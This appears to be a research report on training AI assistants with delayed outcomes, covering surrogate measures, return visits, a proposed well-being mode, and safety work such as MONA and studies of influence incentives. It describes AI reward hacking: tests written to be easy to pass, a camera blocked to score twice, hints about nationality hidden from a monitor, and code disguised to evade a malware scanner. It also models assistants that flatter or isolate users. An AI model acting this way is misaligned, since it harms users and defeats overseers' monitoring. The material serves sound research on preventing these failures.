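Harm to a small group is hard to see in an average. If an assistant lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes 160,000 users per group. If the developer could identify the vulnerable users in advance, 64 of them per group would be enough, and finding 64 would require screening about 3,200 users. It therefore helps to decide in advance whom to look for, such as people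 who mention having no one else to talk to.

A trial with two groups of 40,000 users is small for a service with 700 million weekly users, but it gives only one comparison. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. A developer can test several changes on the same users by randomizing each one separately, provided the changes don't interact much. Even so, delayed outcomes are far better suited to choosing between a few versions of an assistant than to scoring millions of individual replies.

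### Predicting the outcome from earlier signs

Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by tumour size, a surrogate outcome, because they can measure it long before they know how many patients survive. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome.

Their method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment that has run long enough to show the early effects of a treatment but not the later ones. The other follows different people for longer and shows how the early measurements relate to the later outcome. The surrogate index is the average later outcome among people with given early measurements and background characteristics. The difference in this index between the treated and untreated groups estimates the long-term effect.

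Athey and colleagues use the example of a school that wants to know whether smaller classes help more students graduate. Suppose, using numbers made up for this report, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that in older data, each extra point in maths is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. Smaller classes would then raise the graduation rate by an estimated 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

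The estimate relies on three assumptions. The experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. The relationship between early and later outcomes must be the same in both sets of data, a condition called comparability. And the early measurements must capture everything in the treatment's effect that matters for the later outcome. This last one is the surrogate condition:

P(later outcome given early measurements, background and treatment) = P(later outcome given early measurements and background)

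The condition is that class size doesn't further help predict whether a student will graduate once we know their test scores and background. It fails if small classes also teach persistence, which test scores may miss. We can't detect this failure from the two datasets, because one lacks graduation outcomes and the other lacks class sizes.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training programme in California, for which they had nine years of results. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters there, using the relationship between early and later outcomes at three other sites. The prediction came close to the real long-term effects. For employment, its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the full nine years of results. They hope researchers will build a library of surrogates that have passed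 this kind of test for particular kinds of programme.

Practice scores failed badly as a surrogate for exam scores with the maths tutors in Turkey, even though they seem like a good predictor. Suppose that, among students using notes and textbooks, each extra 0.10 in practice goes with an extra 0.05 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.14, so the surrogate index would predict an exam gain of 0.07, but exam scores fell by 0.05. A high practice score meant something different when the student had copied the answer from a chatbot, which violates the surrogate condition.

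A surrogate is also more likely to fail in training than in a trial of a single programme. The California trial evaluated one fixed programme, whereas training searches a huge range of behaviour for whatever raises the surrogate, including behaviour that raises it without helping anyone. Training a tutor on practice scores, for example, would reward tutors like GPT Base as well as tutors like GPT Tutor. A surrogate that worked for the last version of an assistant therefore needs to be checked against real outcomes for the next one.

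### Pinterest's early signs of return

Recommendation systems already train on surrogates at large scale. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, chooses early behaviours that predict whether people will return. Returns are rare, come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation.

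The researchers looked at people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do so from a single day's behaviour, starting with 174 measures such as clicks, saves and searches. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

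Several measures switched between good and bad signs depending on how the researchers counted them. People who clicked on more images than usual were more likely to become regular users. But when the researchers divided clicks by the number of images shown and compared the result with each person's usual rate, a higher rate went with a lower chance of return. The raw count mostly reflected how much people scrolled. Saving images and exploring related ones were good signs under both methods.

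Pinterest then added rewards for deeper activity later in the session and for interest in new subjects, and a penalty for opening an image and quickly leaving it. These rewards cover more than the next click but still arrive within a day.

The first version of the penalty shows why the checks have to continue. It applied to images that people left within one second, and it improved the overall figures for the home page. Longer measurement, however, showed that less regular users were returning less often, so the researchers shortened the limit to half a second for those users. In a month-long randomized test, the new version increased sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.16%, and the numbers of daily and weekly users rose for both groups.

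The evidence for the individual surrogates is observational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. People who save images may return because they are planning a kitchen, and getting others to save more images wouldn't give them that reason to return. The randomized tests are stronger evidence, and they show that ranking with these rewards increased activity over several weeks. Wang and colleagues use "long-term user value" to mean continued engagement, so their results show that a company can train for return visits. The results leave open whether a company should do so, since none of the tests measured whether people were better off.

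### Twelve decisions and one weekly answer

A planned health trial uses a delayed outcome closer to well-being. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a system that decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send someone a suggestion to be active. Its reward is a weekly survey of how the person feels about physical activity, so one survey response serves as the reward for 12 decisions. The trial is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 and will use the system with about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients for 36 weeks.

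A suggestion can lead someone to take a pleasant walk, which may improve that week's answer. It can also annoy them. If the annoyance makes the app seem less useful, the effect on how they feel about exercise may not appear until the week after. The researchers drew these effects in a causal diagram, a map of which events influence which others, and used it to decide what the system should track.

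People will often skip the survey. When they do, the system estimates the missing answer from their steps, a shorter survey and their earlier answers. It also treats a skipped survey as a possible sign that they are tired of the app. This is a sensible way to get some information from missing data, though the system would draw the wrong conclusion if someone skipped the survey because they were on holiday.

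To share out the credit, the system can split each weekly score among the 12 decisions according to what followed each one, such as the number of steps in the next four hours. Those steps serve as a surrogate for the effect on the survey. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a bonus based on how useful the person seems to find the app:

bonus = γ × usefulness next week − usefulness this week

When someone loses patience with the app, the bonus turns negative immediately, before the effect on exercise shows up. Over infinitely many weeks, the discounted bonuses add up to a fixed amount set by the starting point. The bonus therefore gives earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best.

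Before the trial, the researchers compared several designs in a simulation based on 28 people from an earlier study. Designs with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 did better over 36 weeks than those with 0.5. An outcome three weeks away keeps 73% of its weight at 0.9 and 13% at 0.5. But even at 0.9, the standard algorithm, with or without the bonus, did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only the design that combined the bonus with splitting the weekly score did better, and its advantage was small unless the researchers made the suggestions much more effective than in the earlier data.

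These results come entirely from a simulation that shares many assumptions with the system it tests, so the real trial could turn out better or worse. They still give some idea of how hard credit assignment is. The system makes a yes-or-no choice 12 times before each answer, while a chat assistant would write about 100 replies between monthly surveys, each with countless possible wordings.

### What a return visit means

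Return visits are a tempting reward for a chat assistant because the company already records them and they reflect what people do after a conversation. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether return visits are part of the training reward or only help it judge the product.

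A return visit can follow from either benefit or dependence:

| | User is better off | User is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps coming back | Has learned algebra and brings harder problems | Can no longer write a work email alone |
| Stops coming back | Has made up with his sister and needs no more advice | Followed bad advice and lost trust |

A reward for return visits counts both people in the top row as successes and both in the bottom row as failures. It would work well if most users belonged in the top left and bottom right. OpenAI roughly assumes they do, arguing that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. That is plausible for someone who uses it to write code at work, but less so for someone lonely who uses it for company.

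Under the surrogate condition, return visits can stand in for well-being only if similar users who return equally often are equally well off whichever version of the assistant they use. The four-week trial of warmer assistants gives a reason to doubt this, because warmth increased interest in AI companionship but did not improve emotional health. However, the trial measured intentions, not actual visits.

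OpenAI also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But at Pinterest, users returned sooner after longer sessions, and the company built its rewards around deeper sessions. A long session can therefore be a good sign in one product and a bad sign in another, and its meaning can even differ between two uses of the same assistant.

The developer could learn more by looking at what users ask for on each visit. A student who returns with harder problems is probably learning, while one who returns each week with the same kind of problem may not be. The developer could also ask a random sample of willing users to spend a week without the assistant and then test what they can do alone. Someone who has learned from it should manage fairly well. A poor result wouldn't matter for tasks that nobody needs to do unaided, such as translating a menu on holiday.

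OpenAI says in a statement that it changed how it uses feedback after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and that it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. It gives no figures or methods. It also describes a reminder to take a break in long sessions, which conflicts with simply maximizing use, though the reminder may be easy to ignore.

### An opt-in well-being mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. People would choose it for matters such as relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Ordinary approval would remain the target for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge the result immediately.

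In the proposed mode, users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. The company would publish what each mode is trained for and repeat its well-being tests after every major update.

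Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is losing interest. A reassuring reply may be fine once, but weeks of reassurance can put off an honest look at the situation. They suggest three kinds of training signal that could register this, at increasing cost:

| Signal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | Reward replies that, for example, help the user live with uncertainty | Someone must show that these features lead to better outcomes |
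| Prediction from part of a conversation | Train a model to predict the eventual outcome, and use its predictions as earlier rewards | Someone must still decide which outcome counts |
| Comparison of complete histories | Prefer conversations that people later regret less | Someone must collect the outcomes over time |

The first two are surrogates, so they need the kind of checking that Athey and colleagues recommend. Anderson and colleagues propose starting with follow-up surveys days or weeks after a conversation, and using the answers only for evaluation until research has validated them for training. That order is sensible because a bad survey does more harm as a reward, where it changes how the assistant treats everyone, than in evaluation, where it produces a misleading report.

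Making the mode optional eases some of the problems with delayed feedback. People who choose it can agree to follow-up questions, and the company can randomly assign them to different versions. A large company could also get enough responses. If 1% of 700 million weekly users chose the mode and a tenth of them answered the surveys, the company would have 700,000 respondents, enough for eight separate comparisons that could each detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

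The mode also can help only people who choose to use it. The users who thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory had no reason to look for a coach. Even people who want coaching may switch the mode off when it matters, as a student might with an essay due in the morning. People who choose to be challenged probably respond to it better than others would, so results from volunteers may not apply to everyone else.

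Critics may object that the mode would impose its designers' idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that people could choose it, see its reasons and leave it, though they concede that default settings and labels would still steer users. Asking each person which goals to measure would reduce the problem further, but it would make results harder to combine across users, since one might count a promotion as progress and another might count going home at five.

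It is also unclear how much of this requires new training. Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions and interface features are not enough, because they would keep conflicting with a model that has learned to seek approval. They report no experiment to test this, and the results of GPT Tutor and the Flourish app, which both ran on ordinary models, are evidence against it. But the GPT Tutor trial covered single lessons and the Flourish trial lasted six weeks, so the conflict might still appear in longer use.

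A company could test this by giving volunteers the same coaching instructions and randomly assigning half to an ordinary model and half to one trained on earlier users' follow-up answers. If the two groups did equally well several months later, the company could offer the mode without training on delayed outcomes.

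## Whether a longer horizon would be safer

Training an assistant on users' answers several months later would reward good advice, but it would also reward anything else that made those answers more favorable. The assistant could get more reward by lowering users' expectations, taking credit for things that went well, or weakening the friendships that give users something to compare it with. A rater who read its messages one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Training that scored only the latest response would not reward these tactics for their later effects. Some safety researchers therefore want to keep the reward horizon short and have people judge the long-term effects.

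### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2014. His essay, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur takes the action it estimates Hugh would rate most highly after considering it at length. In chess, a goal-directed program would play the move most likely to win, while Arthur would play the move it expects Hugh to think best, so Arthur's play is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is weaker.

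Christiano suggests several ways to raise that limit. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so these can be the ratings Hugh would give if he had hours to think, a team of assistants or even the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine, and the whole system may then play better than he does.

Christiano also expects errors to do less damage under approval training. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and people soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it hard and hide the problem. This is plausible when the carelessness is random, but less convincing when raters share a bias, as in the café example, because approval training would then produce an assistant that reliably encourages people to take risks.

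Hugh's rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes that Hugh either rate the decision by what Arthur knew or make the penalty match the loss. If Hugh rates driving onto a bridge that collapses at −1,000, an invented figure, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9. Comparisons that record only which response a rater preferred also leave out the size of the loss.

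Christiano was least sure whether anyone could build a capable approval-directed agent without also giving it goals of its own. For example, Arthur may need to plan in order to predict what Hugh will approve of.

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Some reward hacks take a single step, such as a flattering reply. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need at least two steps, which earn the reward only in combination.

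At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return. MONA keeps only r₀, the reward for the current step, and replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

r₀ + a₀

Here a₀ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The policy still works through the whole task, and the overseer scores every step. But training adjusts each action using only that action's score, so a high score at step five can't make the action at step one more likely.

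In the terms used earlier for ratings, r₀ is present quality and a₀ is the rater's forecast. Ordinary approval training on single responses already has nearly this form. MONA extends it to tasks with many steps and adds the restriction that the forecast must not depend on the action's observed consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and its own scores, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by making the overseer too optimistic about the current action, so MONA would not stop an assistant from giving the nurse the encouraging answer about the café. They say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy.

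### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests, then a solution. The solution earned reward for the share of those tests it passed. Another copy of Flash scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the difficult cases. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

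This arrangement gives the model a reason to write correct but trivial tests. Suppose that its code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and that both sets are correct:

| | Score for tests | Score for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Easy tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With these invented scores, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither set.

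Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and earned high measured rewards, but its code did badly on thorough, unseen tests. With MONA, the measured rewards were lower, but the code did better on the unseen tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code could influence how the model wrote the tests.

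This is good evidence that the mechanism works, though in a task of only two steps. The researchers also had to tell the model it was a bad programmer, because it already solved the problems too well to leave room for improvement. They note that this may have affected what it learned. If difficult tests are more often wrong, the test score itself slightly favours easy tests, and MONA would not correct that.

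### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA almost always earns a lower measured reward than one trained on the whole task. Some of that loss is intended, as with the easy tests. But the agent also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program. Its 37th move in a 2016 game looked like a blunder to leading players but proved brilliant. An overseer would have forecast a poor result from that move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Similarly, a tutor would not learn an unusual sequence of lessons that works well unless raters could see why it might work.

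If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, a near-zero horizon would not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the forecasts correctly describe how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. The loss in performance therefore depends on how much the overseer fails to foresee.

In Camera Dropbox, another of their experiments, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from DeepMind's released data that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and exact forecasts, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

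Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with those of a model trained on examples. The best version never used the trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how much imperfect forecasts hurt performance, because Heath trained this version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent had barely learned to push boxes, so it had also had little chance to learn the trick.

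Farquhar and colleagues found that when they added noise to the forecasts, the agent needed a horizon of several steps to do the task well. But longer horizons made the camera trick more likely. A developer with poor forecasts would have to find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task well but short enough to avoid the trick.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a step. A chat reply is a natural choice because a rater can read all of it. If an agent works for six hours before it reports back, and those hours count as one step, it could carry out an entire scheme within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they expected people to detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

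Removing a reward for long-term schemes doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue them, since it may have learned goals elsewhere in training. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. This supports a short horizon, but his argument also covers short episodes designed to produce long-term planning. MONA could be an example, since its approval scores reward actions for their expected long-term value.

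### Influence at different horizons

Lengthening the horizon doesn't always strengthen the incentive to influence people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) identify three effects of the horizon, which can work against each other. In their model, a person's way of judging the assistant can change, partly because of what the assistant does. An influence incentive exists if every policy that earns the most reward makes that way of judging different from what it would have been without the assistant.

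Consider an invented assistant that has a series of conversations with the same man, who rates each one from 0 to 1. If it gives him honest advice every time, he always gives 0.6. It has two other options:

- **Flattery.** It tells him he was right about the quarrel with his sister, and he gives 0.8. He then notices that it agrees with everything and gives 0.3 from the next conversation onwards.
- **Isolation.** It spends the first conversation persuading him that his friends give bad advice. He finds this unpleasant and gives 0.3. But he stops asking them, has nothing to compare the assistant with, and gives 0.7 from then on.

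The table shows the total reward with γ = 1.

| Conversations in the episode | Honest advice | Flattery | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

Flattery earns the most reward if training counts a single conversation. Honest advice earns the most over two or three conversations, isolation ties with it at four, and isolation earns the most from five onwards. If the conversations continued indefinitely and training discounted each successive one by a factor γ, honest advice would earn the most only with γ between 0.4 and 0.75.

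The flattery column illustrates one of the effects that Carroll and colleagues describe. A longer horizon can remove an influence incentive by counting a harm that a shorter one leaves out. Their example is clickbait, which wins a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Isolation is an example of a different effect, in which influence lowers reward at first and raises it only later. In the paper's example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first rating is −100 and every later one is +100, so the total becomes positive only at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change permanently from one way of judging to another. If the change allows a higher average reward in the long run,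 it will always yield more total reward over a sufficiently long horizon, because even a small gain per step eventually adds up to more than a one-off loss.

The remaining effect is that a short horizon limits what training can discover. An agent can't practise kinds of influence that take more steps than its episodes allow. This rules out slow manipulation, but it also rules out helpful influence, such as teaching someone a difficult idea over several lessons or giving the student the guidance she needs with her essay.

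The example depends on the man noticing the flattery. If he never noticed and kept giving 0.8, flattery would earn 8.0 over ten conversations and beat everything else at every horizon. A short horizon also doesn't protect people from influence that works immediately. Williams and colleagues found that models manipulated simulated users within one or two turns.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. They also compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when people's preferences change, and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows influence only if each version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as without the system. In Bob's case, the system can meet that condition only by doing nothing.

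### Influence across rounds of retraining

A developer may believe it is training with a one-step horizon when the whole process has a longer one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later learn from. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting readers' clicks better or by making readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change readers "hidden" if the training method would not teach the system to act on it. They found that an apparently harmless change in the method can teach the system to act on it.

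They tested this with a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now but a full point less next time. An agent trained with γ = 0 should ignore that later loss and defect, and agents with ordinary one-step training almost always did.

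Krueger and colleagues then trained many such agents in parallel, still with γ = 0. At intervals they replaced the fifth of agents with the lowest recent rewards with copies of the fifth with the highest. Large groups often learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 each time and one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favoured cooperators even though each agent was trained only on its immediate reward.

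Cooperation here means any sacrifice that improves the agent's future circumstances, including the isolation strategy. Suppose a developer gives different versions of an assistant to different groups of users and compares the versions' ratings after ten conversations. Single-response training discourages isolation, which scores only 0.3 at first. But if one version happens to isolate its users, by then they rate it 0.7, while users of the honest version rate it 0.6. A developer that keeps the higher-rated version keeps the one that isolates people, and the next round of training starts from that version.

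Selection isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues trained another agent with γ = 0 using Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each choice. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. When an agent repeats a choice for long stretches, it mostly experiences that choice in circumstances it has already created, so cooperation appears to earn more than it does. A reward model could make a similar mistake with chat logs. If an assistant often disparages users' friends, and the isolated users rate everything generously, the reward model may learn that such remarks earn high ratings.

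Collecting fresh ratings may not fix the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that people whose preferences the system has already changed may ask for more of the same. Once Bob believes in conspiracies, a new reward model trained on his ratings would favour conspiracy theories.

Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the game so that no agent benefited from the circumstances it had created. In the simple tests, this brought the behaviour close to the level of ordinary one-step training. A chat company could do something similar by giving each user a randomly chosen version of the model in every conversation. If one version isolated a user, that user would rate all the versions generously, so the version responsible would gain no advantage. But the company could no longer tell which version had harmed users' skills or friendships, because every user would have used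 them all.

The remedy also failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and affected which kinds of reader came back. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner but changed their readers' interests more. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can exploit them but not how large they are among real readers. Ordinary one-step training succeeded in the game, which is some evidence for short horizons and suggests that the danger comes mainly from how developers choose between versions and reuse their data.

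### The premise in dispute

Let G be the change in the immediate reward when an assistant influences someone instead of giving honest advice. Let L be the resulting change in all the later rewards that the developer measures. With γ = 1,

one-step training favours the influence if G > 0

long-horizon training favours the influence if G + L > 0

Over ten conversations, flattery has G = +0.2 and L = −2.7, so only one-step training favours it. Isolation has G = −0.3 and L = +0.9, so only long-horizon training favours it.

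Those who favor a longer horizon assume that harmful influence eventually lowers the measured outcome by more than it raised the immediate reward. Defenders of short horizons expect a highly capable system to find strategies for which this isn't true, because they raise the measurement while harming people in ways no one recognizes. Carroll and colleagues take neither side in general, because the answer depends on the kind of influence and the setting.

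The premise's plausibility depends on which outcome the developer measures. A mathematics exam taken without help would expose a tutor that had done all the work, but a satisfaction survey or a count of return visits would reward a tutor for isolating students. Even with an exam, a tutor could raise its average score by discouraging weak students from taking it.

Defenders of short horizons also make an assumption, that overseers can usually recognize harmful influence when they read it and will give it a low immediate score. The GPT-4o update and the simulated users show how badly this assumption can fail with raw user ratings. Farquhar and colleagues respond that the optimization horizon should stay short and that overseers should be improved by other means, such as AI assistance. They prefer this to the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues used, even though those ratings corrected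 false claims about products.

### Optimizing, monitoring and correcting raters

A developer can learn from delayed outcomes without making them the reward. It has at least three ways to use the results of a follow-up survey or test:

| Use | What a result changes | How harmful influence could still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing | The score of the responses that led to it | By improving the result in any way at all |
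| Monitoring | Whether people investigate or withdraw a version | Through repeated choices between versions |
| Correcting raters | The guidance that raters use for later responses | If raters approve of the influence when they read it |

Suppose follow-up tests show that students learn less when the assistant writes their essays. A developer could optimize for the test results directly, by adding each student's score to the reward for the replies that student received. Or it could show its raters the finding and ask them to mark down finished essays in future. Under the second approach, no student's score would be part of the reward, so the assistant would gain nothing by steering a particular student. A strategy such as isolating a user from friends would also have to get past a rater who reads the assistant's remarks about those friends.

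Correcting raters still works badly if the findings are wrong. If isolated users report being very satisfied, the developer may tell raters to reward whatever the assistant did. But the raters can object, which they couldn't do if the developer fitted a reward model directly to the survey answers. Such a model could score each reply immediately, so the episode would be one step long, but training would still optimize the delayed outcome.

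Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows why a one-step episode isn't enough. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, but not MONA, taught the model to hint at nationality through its wording, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. But the hints came back when the researchers kept the one-step horizon and based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application.

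They therefore rank methods of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, approval depends on whether an action would help the overseer complete the task personally. In a less restrictive method, which they expect will often be the right one, it depends on how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. In the method that relies most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and copies it into the approval score, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

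Monitoring loses some of its value when its results are used in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If the scanner only alerts people, they can stop the agent. If training also penalizes the agent for each alert, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training on the alerts to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it.

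Their loan experiment supports only part of this warning. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality and found almost none, even though nationality was affecting the decisions. A monitor that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid its hints, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

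A developer can also optimize against a monitoring test without adding its results to the reward. Suppose a follow-up test catches 90% of harmful versions of an assistant. A single harmful version then has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer keeps making small changes and resubmitting, and each harmful version has an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one has passed reaches 90% after 22 attempts. Finding out why the first version failed, and testing the repaired version on new users with a different measure, would select much less strongly for versions that happen to pass the original test.
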